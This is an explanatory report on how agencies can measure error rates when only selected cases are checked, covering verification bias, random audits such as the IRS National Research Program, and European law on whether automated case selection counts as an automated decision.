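Medical researchers call this problem verification bias and met it decades before computer scientists did. Men usually have a prostate biopsy only if their blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above some threshold. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors therefore have little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. If doctors verify only positive results, a test looks better at detecting disease than it is, and worse at identifying healthy people. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*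 cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method for correcting estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients' diagnoses are verified. Suppose a test is positive for 200 of 1,000 patients. Doctors verify 150 of the positive results and find the disease in 90, but they verify only 40 of the 800 negative results and find it in 2. Among verified patients, the test detected 90 of 92 cases, or 98%. Their method takes the disease rate among verified patients with each test result and applies it to all patients with that result. That gives 60% of 200, or 120 sick patients with a positive result, and 5% of 800, or 40 with a negative one. By this estimate, the test detected 120 of 160 cases, or 75%.

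The corrected figure depends heavily on the two sick patients with negative results. The estimate would be 86% if doctors had found one such patient and 67% if they had found three. According to the simulation study of these corrections, they are inadequate when there are few such patients. Agencies often have the same problem because they rarely check cases with low scores.

The method also assumes that doctors chose which patients to verify based on the test result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the test's predictive value, the medical name for the hit rate, then needs no correction. An agency that checks every flagged case, or chooses among its flags by lot, gets a fair hit rate for the flags as a whole. If staff pick out the flagged files that look worst, the hit rate describes only the files they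 picked.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) brought the issue to machine learning with the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the next hearing only if the judge releases him. Researchers have since found the same gap in many other fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit, hiring, policing, child welfare and financial auditing among them. New systems are hard to test because the data were, as D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

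### Assuming that the file contains every reason

The simplest remedy is to assume that cases with the same records have the same error rate, whether or not anyone examined them. The agency can then estimate the rate for each kind of case from the examined cases and apply it to the unexamined ones, as Begg and Greenes did with test results. De Groot and colleagues stress that an agency cannot test this assumption with the data it has, because nobody recorded the reasons for selection that could make it false.

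The assumption that cases were selected only for recorded reasons is most believable when software alone chose them, since the software used only what was on file. But if the software selects every case above a cut-off score and none below it, the agency has no examined cases from which to estimate the outcomes of low-scoring ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when there are no hidden reasons for selection.

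Agencies thus tend to have one of two problems. When officials choose freely, they check some cases of nearly every kind, but they use facts that are not on file. Software that chooses by a fixed cut-off uses only facts on file, but whole groups of cases are never checked. Systems in which staff choose from a list made by software can have both problems.

### Comparing lenient and strict examiners

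When courts assign cases to judges at random, each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, so differences between judges can help evaluate a selector. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method called contraction on this idea.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss their hearing, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 do. To test an algorithm, researchers take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm detain the 200 it considers riskiest. If 90 of those 200 missed their hearing, the remaining 700 include 90 who did, compared with the strict judge's 105. The algorithm does better at the same release rate, and the researchers don't have to guess what any detained defendant would have done.

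*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one of its simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without more crime. These gains concern the outcome the algorithm predicts, but a judge may also care about other things, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequality.

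The outcome of a benefit claim or tax return becomes known only when someone examines it, so the examiner who opens the most cases is the most useful for measurement. Suppose a lenient and a strict examiner are each randomly assigned 1,000 claims. The lenient examiner opens 100 and finds 40 errors, and the strict one opens 300 and finds 70. The two sets should contain about the same number of errors, so the lenient examiner missed at least about 30.

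The agency can estimate an upper limit if it further assumes that examiners open the most suspicious files first. The strict examiner found 30 more errors in 200 extra checks, a rate of 15%. The 700 claims that the strict examiner left unchecked should then have an error rate of at most 15%, or 105 errors. The error rate across all claims would lie between 7% and 17.5%. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 77% based on the strict examiner's results alone.

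The comparison fails if managers give the difficult claims to experienced staff, because the examiners then receive different kinds of claims. It also fails if the strict examiner is better at recognising errors, or quicker to call something an error. British councils that work down their ranked lists of Housing Benefit claims to different depths resemble lenient and strict examiners, but claimants were not randomly assigned to councils. The method also gives no information about claims that the software never sent to staff.

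### Weighting by a known chance of selection

An agency avoids most of these difficulties if it selects cases partly at random and records each case's chance of selection. For example, it could sort 10,000 claims into three bands by risk score and check a random sample from each. Each checked claim then represents unchecked ones in its band. Its weight is 1 divided by its chance of being checked, so a low-scoring claim with a 2% chance counts 50 times.

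| Risk score | Claims | Chance of a check | Checked | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Low | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 920 | 233 | | 850 |

The hit rate is 233 out of 920, or 25%, but the estimated error rate in the pool is 8.5%. The weights also show that even if the agency checked every high-scoring claim, it would find only about 400 of the 850 errors.

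Without the recorded chances of selection, the 920 checks would be consistent with any error rate from 2.3% to 93.1%. With them, only sampling error remains, and the rate is roughly between 6.5% and 10.5%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the low band, where three wrong claims represent 150, so extra checks there would improve the estimate most.

The chances of selection used in the calculation must be the ones that really applied, and none can be zero. If a manager adds a few files on a hunch, the agency should leave them out of the calculation. If the agency did not record the chances, it can try to estimate them from the features on file, but that again assumes the file contains every reason for selection. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the true chances of testing, including the hidden reasons, prevented the reversed ranking, but weights based only on the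 features available to the model did not.

Agencies that use software to grade work can face the same problem. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that have a language model grade every customer service record and ask people to audit some of them, typically those on which the model seems unsure. Because this selection makes the audited records unusual, the paper proves, the plain average of their outcomes can stay biased however many records people audit. Using only the model's grades does not solve the problem, because the model may favour some kinds of answer, such as long ones, whether or not they are right.

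Their remedy uses both sources. Let *F* be the model's grade for a record, *Y* the human verdict, *A* equal to 1 if someone audited the record and 0 if not, and *π* the recorded chance of an audit:

estimate = average of *F* + average of (*A*/*π*) × (*Y* − *F*)

Both averages run over all the records. The first costs little but may be biased, and the second corrects it with the weighted disagreements between people and the model. When the model's grades are closer to the human verdicts, the weights magnify smaller disagreements and the organisation needs fewer audits. In a test on customer support tickets, the method chose the best version of a system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of auditing by 90%. An agency estimating an error rate should expect to save less, because choosing the best of several systems may take less precision than measuring any one of them.

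### Limiting what hidden reasons can do

An agency that has no recorded chances and no comparable examiners can still replace the hopeless range with a conditional one. It has to state how strongly it thinks hidden reasons could have affected selection. The ratio *a*/*b* from the phone-call example measures this, and a formula in *AccretionLink* (2026), a paper on a privacy problem, converts it into an error rate. If *r* is the hit rate and *λ* is how many times likelier a wrong case was to be selected than a correct one, then:

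error rate in the pool = *r* / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*r*)

In the phone-call example, *r* is 60% and *λ* is 13.5, and the formula gives the true rate of 10%. For the agency with a hit rate of 40%, a *λ* of 1 gives 40%, a *λ* of 5 gives about 12%, and a *λ* of 10 gives about 6%. So if the agency can justify assuming that wrong cases were between one and ten times as likely as correct ones to be selected, the error rate lies between about 6% and 40%.

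The bound is only as good as the limit on *λ*, which cannot be derived from the case results. Comparing examiners or drawing a small random sample could help justify a limit. In 2025 Rambachan and colleagues published a general framework for this kind of bound, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to evaluate predictions under different restrictions on how selection worked. *Hidden Tails* (2026) adds a method for choosing which missing outcomes to collect, ranking them by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

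Liu and colleagues show that an agency can sometimes compare two selectors without assuming any limit on how much unrecorded factors influenced which cases were selected. They assume that the existing rule is right about every case with an unknown outcome, which is the assumption most favorable to it. If a rival is still more accurate, it is more accurate whatever the unknown outcomes are.

Suppose a new selector would drop 400 of the old selector's flags and add 100 cases that nobody has checked. Staff had checked all 400 dropped cases and found that 300 should not have been flagged, so the new selector is right about 300 of them and wrong about 100. Even if it is also wrong about all 100 cases it adds, it is right about 300 of the 500 cases on which the two selectors disagree, while the old one is right about 200. The new selector therefore makes fewer mistakes overall.

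The result treats a needless check and a missed error as equally bad, which few agencies would accept. It also requires that the examined cases of every recorded kind include both wrong and correct ones, so it does not apply to a system with a rigid cut-off. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and the applications to real data.

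### What an agency can claim from its own results

The agency that audited 2,000 of 100,000 cases and found 800 errors can state that 40% of the audited cases were wrong and that the pool contained at least 800 errors. It can also state that it checked 1,200 people and found no error, a figure agencies publish less readily. All three statements depend on the checks being right. An agency that counts unanswered letters as errors, as the IRS did, would overstate the first two figures and understate the third.

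An agency that checks only the cases its software selects cannot claim from those results alone that the software finds most of the errors, that errors are rare among the people it does not select, or that it does better than random selection. A rising hit rate does not prove that the software has improved, either. If the 1,000 highest-scoring cases contain 500 errors and the next 1,000 contain 300, an agency that loses half its staff and cuts its checks from 2,000 to 1,000 will see its hit rate rise from 40% to 50% while it finds 300 fewer errors. Hit rates from different years are comparable only if the agency checked a similar share of a similar pool of cases.

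The same limit applies to comparisons between groups. Among the applicants the model referred, DWP found that employees refused payment to older applicants less often. This is sound evidence about needless checks, but it does not show how many wrong requests from younger applicants the model let through.

Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate a system's performance, and that documentation for the EU's AI Act, which requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, could contain this mistake. An agency could avoid it by publishing, next to any hit rate, how many cases were in the pool, how many it examined and how it chose them. If it also estimates the error rate in the whole pool, it should give either the recorded chances of selection or the limit it has assumed for *λ*, so that a reader who thinks a factor of ten is too low can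 recalculate the range with twenty.

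## Random audits as a reference sample

To estimate the error rate across all its cases, an agency has to check some that its software would have left alone. The simplest way is a random audit, a check of a case drawn by chance. Because the draw does not depend on tips, hunches or scores, the hidden reasons for choosing cases that distort the results of targeted checks cannot distort the sample.

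### What random draws measure

Suppose the agency with 100,000 claims has checked 1,000 random ones over several years and found 50 wrong. It can estimate that 5% of all its claims are wrong, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, or between 3,650 and 6,350 wrong claims. If its software leads staff to 300 errors a year, they find between 4.7% and 8.2% of the errors.

The same 1,000 claims can test a new model before the agency uses it. The agency already knows which claims are wrong, so it can have the model score all 1,000 and see whether the wrong ones get the highest scores. Claims that the old software selected are a poor test, because the new model may select claims that nobody has checked. If staff can check only 1% of the pool, however, only the ten highest-scoring claims in the sample matter, and ten are too few to tell a hit rate of 30% from one of 50%. The top 100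 claims give a steadier estimate, but a model with a high hit rate in its top 10% may still have a low one in its top 1%.

Random audits also allow a fair comparison between groups, because they show how common errors are in each group, including errors that targeted audits missed. Elzayn and colleagues needed such data to compare underreporting by Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

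A random sample may include too few people from a small group to estimate their error rate precisely. If 10% of claimants belong to a minority, 1,000 random draws include only about 100 of them, and the margin of error for their error rate is about 4.3 points. The agency could instead draw 500 claims from the minority and 500 from everyone else, then weight the results by each group's real size. The margin for the minority would shrink to 1.9 points, while the margin for the whole pool would grow from 1.4 to 1.7.

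### The price of 100 draws

If the agency can do 1,000 checks a year and selects 100 of them at random, it should find about 5 errors in those 100 and 270 in the 900 targeted checks. If it targeted all 1,000, it would find 300. Using the random sample therefore means finding about 25 fewer errors and checking 25 more people whose claims were correct.

The real loss is probably smaller, because the agency would give up the 100 claims at the bottom of its ranked list, which should have a lower hit rate than the 30% average. If their hit rate were 15%, the loss would be 10 errors.

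The agency learns little from the first year of random audits. The margin of error is about 4 points on an error rate of 5%, and if the agency finds five wrong claims, an exact calculation gives a range of 1.6% to 11.3% for the true rate. After ten years the margin falls to 1.4 points, provided the error rate has stayed about the same. By then the agency has missed up to 250 errors that it could have found with targeted audits.

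Whether random audits are worthwhile depends on what the agency does with the results. If the random cases help it train a model that raises the hit rate from 30% to 33%, the 900 targeted checks would find 27 more errors a year, enough to cover the cost of the random ones. If nobody acts on the results, the agency has lost money and bothered more people without any benefit.

Random checks are nearly useless for very rare targets. If 1 in 100,000 air passengers is someone the police would want to stop, officers who searched 1,000 random passengers would have about a 1% chance of finding one. If they found nobody, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%. Among 100 million passengers, that would allow for up to 300,000 such people, when the real number is 1,000.

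### The National Research Program

The IRS has drawn research audits at random since tax year 2001 under its National Research Program. It sorts returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and the credits claimed, and draws at random within each group. Weights restore each group to its real share of taxpayers. Examiners go through a return almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers a few issues. These audits are expensive, so the IRS does few of them. Elzayn and colleagues put them at about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014. The researchers simulated other selection rules using nearly 72,000 research audits, which is about five years of the program at its 2014 size.

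Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS also uses its research audits to build the Discriminant Function, a formula that scores returns to select some of its ordinary audits. The IRS does not use ordinary audits for this, so the formula is not based on its own selections.

The program is best known for estimating the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS estimated it at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The breakdown by type of income is more useful for choosing whom to audit. Taxpayers misreported about 1% of the income that employers or others reported to the IRS and withheld tax on, but about 55% of the income on which the IRS got little or no outside information.

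Some of the findings would never have come from targeted audits. About 65% of sole proprietors, who run an unincorporated business alone, understated their business income, by $13,500 on average. But 7.5% overstated it, by about $3,500, and an agency looking for unpaid tax has no reason to select them. Of an estimated 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income, 37% moved into a higher income bracket after the audit. Software that relied on reported income would have put them in the wrong income group.

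Random audit results arrive late. The IRS published its 2014–2016 tax gap estimate in October 2022, and its later figures assume that people still comply at the same rate. It also gives no margin of error for the tax gap, because it uses different methods for different taxes and finds their errors hard to combine. The estimate therefore lacks one of the main benefits of drawing cases at random, a known margin of error.

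### Errors that a full audit misses

A random sample shows how many errors examiners find, which may be fewer than the claims contain. If examiners recognise 90% of wrong claims, an agency with a true error rate of 5% will measure 4.5%, however many claims it samples.

The IRS tries to correct for the unreported income its examiners miss by comparing their results. Suppose two examiners each audit 20 similar plumbers, and one finds $100,000 of unreported income while the other finds $200,000. If the second is the best examiner available, the IRS assumes the first missed $100,000. This technique, called detection controlled estimation, raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the estimate for sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion.

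Nearly half of the estimate therefore rests on a statistical adjustment. The estimate will be too low if even the best examiner misses some kinds of evasion, and too high if some examiners see errors where there are none. IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether it was too high or too low. Testing the adjustment in the field is difficult because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. In a trial on returns showing more than $30 million of income, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues than the usual research examiners did, which suggests that the adjustment misses some evasion at the highest incomes.

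Random audits still have an advantage even when examiners miss errors, because the examiners would often miss the same errors in a targeted audit. An agency can use the random sample to estimate how many errors its staff would find if they checked everyone, which is often the number it needs to plan its checks.

### Mixing chance with targeting

An agency can combine random and targeted checks. Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, designed Adaptive Bin Sampling, which gives every return some chance of an audit and riskier returns a higher one. A model predicts how much tax an audit would recover, a formula turns the predictions into scores, and the software sorts the returns into bins. It then draws a bin, with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, and picks a return from that bin at random.

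Suppose three bins hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 returns, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the agency can do 600 audits. About 60 go to the first bin, 180 to the second and 360 to the third, so a return's chance of being audited is roughly 1%, 6% or 36%, depending on its bin. The agency can then use these chances to weight the results and get an unbiased estimate. One setting in the formula makes the selection more random or more targeted.

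The researchers tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year the software could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, and it learned the results a year late. In the table, the error is the gap between the estimated and true average underreported tax, averaged over 20 runs, and the spread is its standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Underreported tax found | Audits that changed less than $200 | Average error | Spread |
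|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Bins, set for more revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| About 10% random, the rest targeted | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Targeted only | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |

Adding some randomness to audit selection cost little revenue. The difference between targeting alone and the bins was at most $3.1 million over the whole period, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so some of the difference may be due to luck. Random audits alone found less than a third as much revenue.

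The test favored methods that use little random selection, because every method, including pure targeting, began with two years of random audits, which gave its model representative data to start from. The test may also have understated the loss from replacing targeted audits with random ones. The software chose about one return in 17, whereas the IRS audits about one in 185, so targeting in a real pool could concentrate on more extreme cases.

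Henderson and colleagues reject the last two rows because the population estimates in them came from a model and were biased. They consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. But the choice looks harder when the average error and the spread are combined. By that measure, the method with 10% random audits was typically about 10% away from the truth, compared with 15% for random audits alone and 25% for the steadier version of the bins.

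Averaging several years of estimates reduces their spread, but a bias can persist, which favors the unbiased method. The researchers could measure the bias only because they already had the result for every return in the pool. An agency would not have those results, so it would not know whether its model was off by 6% or 16%. It could reasonably use the model's estimate for internal planning and a weighted random estimate for the figures it gives parliament or Congress.

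US budget guidelines from 2018 asked agencies to estimate the percentage of improper payments to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, though a 2021 revision left them more discretion. If 5% of claims are wrong, an agency needs about 200 random checks to estimate the error rate that precisely. Estimating the amount of money paid in error takes more checks, because a few large errors can change the total.

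A newer method uses the results of spot checks to set how many cases get a full check. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, consider an AI system that attaches a confidence score to each of its decisions. An expert checks every decision whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks the others at a low, fixed rate. The method aims to keep the share of all errors that go unchecked close to a chosen target.

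After each error the expert finds, the threshold moves by a number of steps:

steps = (1 − *π* − *α*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the expert would check that decision and *α* is the target. Suppose the spot-check rate and the target are both 10%. An error among the decisions that the expert always checks lowers the threshold by 0.1 of a step. An error found in a spot check raises it by 8 steps, because there are probably about nine others like it that nobody saw. The expert then checks more decisions in full.

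The method guarantees a limit on how far the share of escaped errors can differ from the target, regardless of how errors arise. If each step is 0.01 on the confidence scale, the limit is 110 divided by the expected number of errors. That is 2.2 percentage points for 5,000 expected errors, but more than 100% for 50, which makes the guarantee useless. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a different measure for rare errors.

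The method suits few benefits or tax agencies as they work now, because it fixes the share of errors that may go undetected and lets the number of checks vary, while their staff can do only a limited number of checks. It also assumes that the expert is always right. The researchers tested it on screening harmful requests to language models, annotating text and labelling data, where it needed substantially fewer checks than the alternatives. It might work for a government tool that sorts consultation replies, if staff can read more of them when spot checks find too many errors.

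### AI in the research sample

The IRS has begun to use models to choose its research audits, after cutting their number sharply.

| Tax year | Research audits (approximate) | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Random within groups, with three years pooled for each estimate |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only the cases it needed to estimate improper payments |
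| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Random within redesigned groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half the old way, half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI, first sample only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI, both samples |

In the new process, models predict each return's risk and the likely change in tax. The IRS then selects two samples. For the first, it groups returns by how much it might learn from them about errors that are new or that recent research audits have seldom covered, and draws 1,500 returns at random from within these groups. Every return has a chance of selection. For the second, it picks the 2,500 remaining returns most likely to produce a large change in tax.

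Only the first sample can serve as a reference sample without further assumptions. The second is a targeted selection for research, so the IRS may learn a lot about wealthy taxpayers from it but cannot use it to estimate how common errors are. With 1,500 random returns instead of 14,200, margins of error would be about three times as wide, unless the new subgroups make up some of the difference.

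The cut affects some groups more than others. The old sample included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, and the redesigned one has included fewer than 500. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether a selection rule treats Black claimants differently by simulating audits of the top 1.45% of EITC returns. Ignoring the sampling weights, that is about 36 returns in an old yearly sample and 7 in a new one, so repeating the test would take many years of new samples.

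IRS officials accept that the smaller sample makes the tax gap estimate less certain, and the agency is looking into adding results from ordinary audits. Those results would bring the selective labels problem back into the estimate unless the IRS can correct for how it chose those cases.

GAO's main criticism was that the IRS had no plan for judging the new process. The IRS drew samples with both the old and new methods for 2019, which gave it a good comparison, but it dropped the old method for later years before it had the results. It was tracking how often audits ended without a change and how much tax they added, but had not decided what figures would count as success. Officials said they wanted to allow for unforeseen circumstances. That is a weak reason, since an agency can set a target and later explain why it missed it. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendations, which included completing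 the models' documentation, and said it could still go back to the old method.

### Compliant people and deterrence

Critics object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, 53.1% of random audits changed a return by less than $200, compared with 36.5% when software chose every return. A line-by-line examination is also harder on taxpayers than an ordinary check. The objection has had some influence, since the researchers report continuing pressure to shrink the research sample.

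An agency can reduce the burden of random audits without giving up the sample. It has no reason to suspect people it picked at random, so it could pay their claims on time and check them afterwards. It could also tell them they were chosen at random, which would spare them the suspicion that comes with a flag. Spreading a few random checks across everyone is arguably fairer than sending all the checks to groups that the software rates as high-risk.

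Some supporters add that random audits deter cheating, because nobody can be sure of escaping a check by looking ordinary. The best evidence on audits and honesty comes from *Unwilling or unable to cheat* (2011), in which Henrik Kleven and colleagues analysed a Danish experiment that assigned stricter enforcement at random. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit both significantly affected self-reported income, but not income reported by third parties.

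American research has found that misreporting is concentrated in income that no one else reports to the IRS. People whose employers report their wages have little to hide, so the threat of an audit doesn't change what they report. Random audits can deter only people with something to hide, which is a reason to draw more of the sample from the self-employed.

The Danish result does not show that a small research sample deters anyone. A letter warns one person directly, while the American program in 2021 covered about one return in 37,000, if taxpayers filed about as many returns as in 2014. Knowing that figure would hardly change how someone filed. Henderson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing can make people less compliant later. Random audits are therefore easier to defend as a way of measuring errors than as a deterrent.

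## Does selection count as an automated decision in law?

An agency can break the law by leaving case selection to software, even if it knows from random audits how accurate the selection is. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice treats this right as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Tax and benefits agencies normally need such a law.

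If selection falls under Article 22, people can also ask an official to review their case, give their own view, contest the decision and get an explanation of the software's logic. If it does not, they can rely only on the general rules of data protection and administrative law.

### Three tests

Article 22 applies when all of these are true:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which can include profiling.
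3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Suppose software scores benefit claims and sends any above 0.8 to an official. One claim scores 0.83, and the official checks the file and stops the benefit. The software chose the claim on its own, but that choice did not change the claimant's legal position. Stopping the benefit did, but an official made that decision. Neither step passes all three tests on its own, and the legal dispute is about whether to assess them separately.

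Under the second test, a decision is solely automated unless human involvement is real. According to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, the official must have the power and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. If the official always follows the software's recommendation, the decision is still solely automated.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

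The German credit agency SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out their score. SCHUFA gave only a general answer and argued that the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case a low score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include working out a probability, and found that the effect was significant because the bank's action depended on the score. Under a narrower reading, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would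 not have owed one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

Public bodies divide work in a similar way when a ministry scores claims and a council reviews them, as with Housing Benefit in Britain. If a council reviews 100 flagged claims and stops payment on 30, its final decisions follow the flag in 30% of cases, far from SCHUFA's "almost always". But the council opened all 100 reviews because of the score, so SCHUFA helps the other 70 claimants only if a review by itself affects them significantly.

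### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered preparatory scores in cases that drivers had brought against the taxi platforms Uber and Ola. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), an opinion from Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts as the Dutch state's advocate, quotes these rulings at length.

Ola's software calculated a "fraud probability score" and labelled drivers as suspicious or not. Ola said the score was for internal use, but the court held that Article 22 still applied. Ola used the score to decide whether to take further measures against a driver, and a bad score implied a serious accusation that could reach the regulator and cost the driver his licence. One driver had struggled to clear his name because he did not know what the suspicion was based on. The drivers' scores were good in the end, but the court did not think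 this made the scores less important.

Uber's software only averaged passengers' ratings. The court found that the average significantly affected drivers, although indirectly, because Uber could deactivate an account based on it.

These rulings support the view that a score can count as a decision before anyone acts on it, and even when it clears the person scored. But the drivers' income was at stake, whereas a routine question about a tax return threatens few people's livelihoods. Pels Rijcken considers the case law just as relevant to public bodies. That is convincing on the meaning of "decision" but less convincing on how much a check affects someone.

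### What an explanation must contain

Anyone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit assessment.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. A description of every step would not be enough either. It might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest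 in secrecy.

The Dutch data protection authority published draft practical guidance on the right to explanation on 21 April 2026, with a consultation until 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations would describe the process in general terms beforehand, including the categories of data and their weights. On request, they would also explain the individual decision, including the data used and any intermediate scores. They could limit an explanation to stop people gaming the system, but they would need a concrete reason and would have to tell the person about the limit.

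An explanation of this kind could have exposed the nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare benefits model. A non-Dutch parent near the cut-off could have learned that the same application from a Dutch citizen would have gone through unchecked. But these rules cover only decisions under Article 22, so if selection for a check falls outside it, the parent has no right to this explanation.

### The state advocate's answer

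The Dutch finance ministry asked Pels Rijcken whether the tax administration and the benefits office were making automated decisions in the legal sense. Both use automated rules to decide which returns and applications staff will check and which the computer will settle alone. If the rules flag more returns than tax staff can handle, a further automated selection takes their workload into account.

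The question is more pressing under Dutch law, because Section 40 of the act implementing the GDPR lets public bodies make automated decisions that are necessary for their legal duties or public tasks, but not if those decisions are based on profiling. Decisions based on profiling need a specific law.

The ministry supplied ten sample rules, and the lawyers classed eight as profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. One of the eight flags people who deduct mortgage interest for the first time, because first-time claimants often make mistakes. It applies experience with a group to an individual who may have made no mistake. The other two rules only compare facts. One compares a deduction with the legal maximum for the taxpayer's age, and the other checks a claimed disability credit against official records.

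In its opinion of 12 March 2024, the firm concluded that selection in all likelihood significantly affects people. Someone who is selected may be legally required to supply more information, may wait longer for a decision, and is more likely to have errors discovered. A check one year may also lead to checks in later years. The firm thought a court would probably consider the possible results of the whole process, as the Amsterdam judges had.

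The opinion also gives the opposing arguments that a check does not determine the content of the final decision and that the law allows the authorities to check anyone. The lawyers replied that using a general power selectively exposes some people to a higher risk of disadvantage. They acknowledged that no court had settled the matter and that judges, possibly European ones, would have to decide it.

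### The data protection authority's answer

On 10 October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave the finance ministry a different answer. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) agrees that "decision" and "profiling" are broad terms. Any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual is a decision. If software marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

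The authority limits Article 22 through the third test instead. It assesses the consequences of selection roughly as follows:

| Consequence of being selected | Significant effect? |
|---|---|
| Having to supply more information | Normally no |
| A foreseeable, regular check that delays a tax assessment | Normally no |
| A full examination of a small business's books | Normally no |
| A higher chance that the authorities find a real error | No |
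| Full checks repeated year after year | Possibly |
| An unannounced home visit triggered only by software | Possibly |
| Automatic storage or sharing of the result for other uses | Readily yes |

The case in the last row resembles the one in the SyRI judgment, where the court found that a risk report had a significant effect partly because agencies could keep and share it. An agency that wants to do this automatically needs a specific law with safeguards.

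For other risk selection, the authority requires no specific law if the agency meets five conditions:

- It has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- It regularly checks for discrimination afterwards.
- Consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.
- Selection has no other significant effects automatically.
- People can find out that selection took place and, at the latest with the final decision, why.

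The official must understand how the selection rule works and how it affects the outcome. The authority also applies the ruling on airline passenger data to risk selection in general, so agencies cannot use criteria that are too opaque for people to prove discrimination in court.

The authority also considers part of Section 40 of the Dutch act invalid under EU law, because it leaves each public body to create the Article 22 safeguards that are supposed to bind that body. Agencies must therefore find the protection in other laws. The general act on administrative law is often enough, because it requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions and allows people to object.

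### Returns that nobody reads

The two opinions differ most over the returns that software does not flag. The computer turns these returns into tax assessments, which are legal obligations to pay, without human involvement. Pels Rijcken thought a court would probably see the selection as a decision with legal effects, because it can lead directly to an automatic assessment. Since the selection uses profiling, the tax administration would then need a specific law for its entire automated route.

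Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens avoids this by separating the process into two decisions. The decision not to flag a return uses profiling but has no significant effect, because the assessment follows what the taxpayer declared. The assessment has a legal effect but relies on the declared figures and other known facts, not on a profile, so Section 40 allows it.

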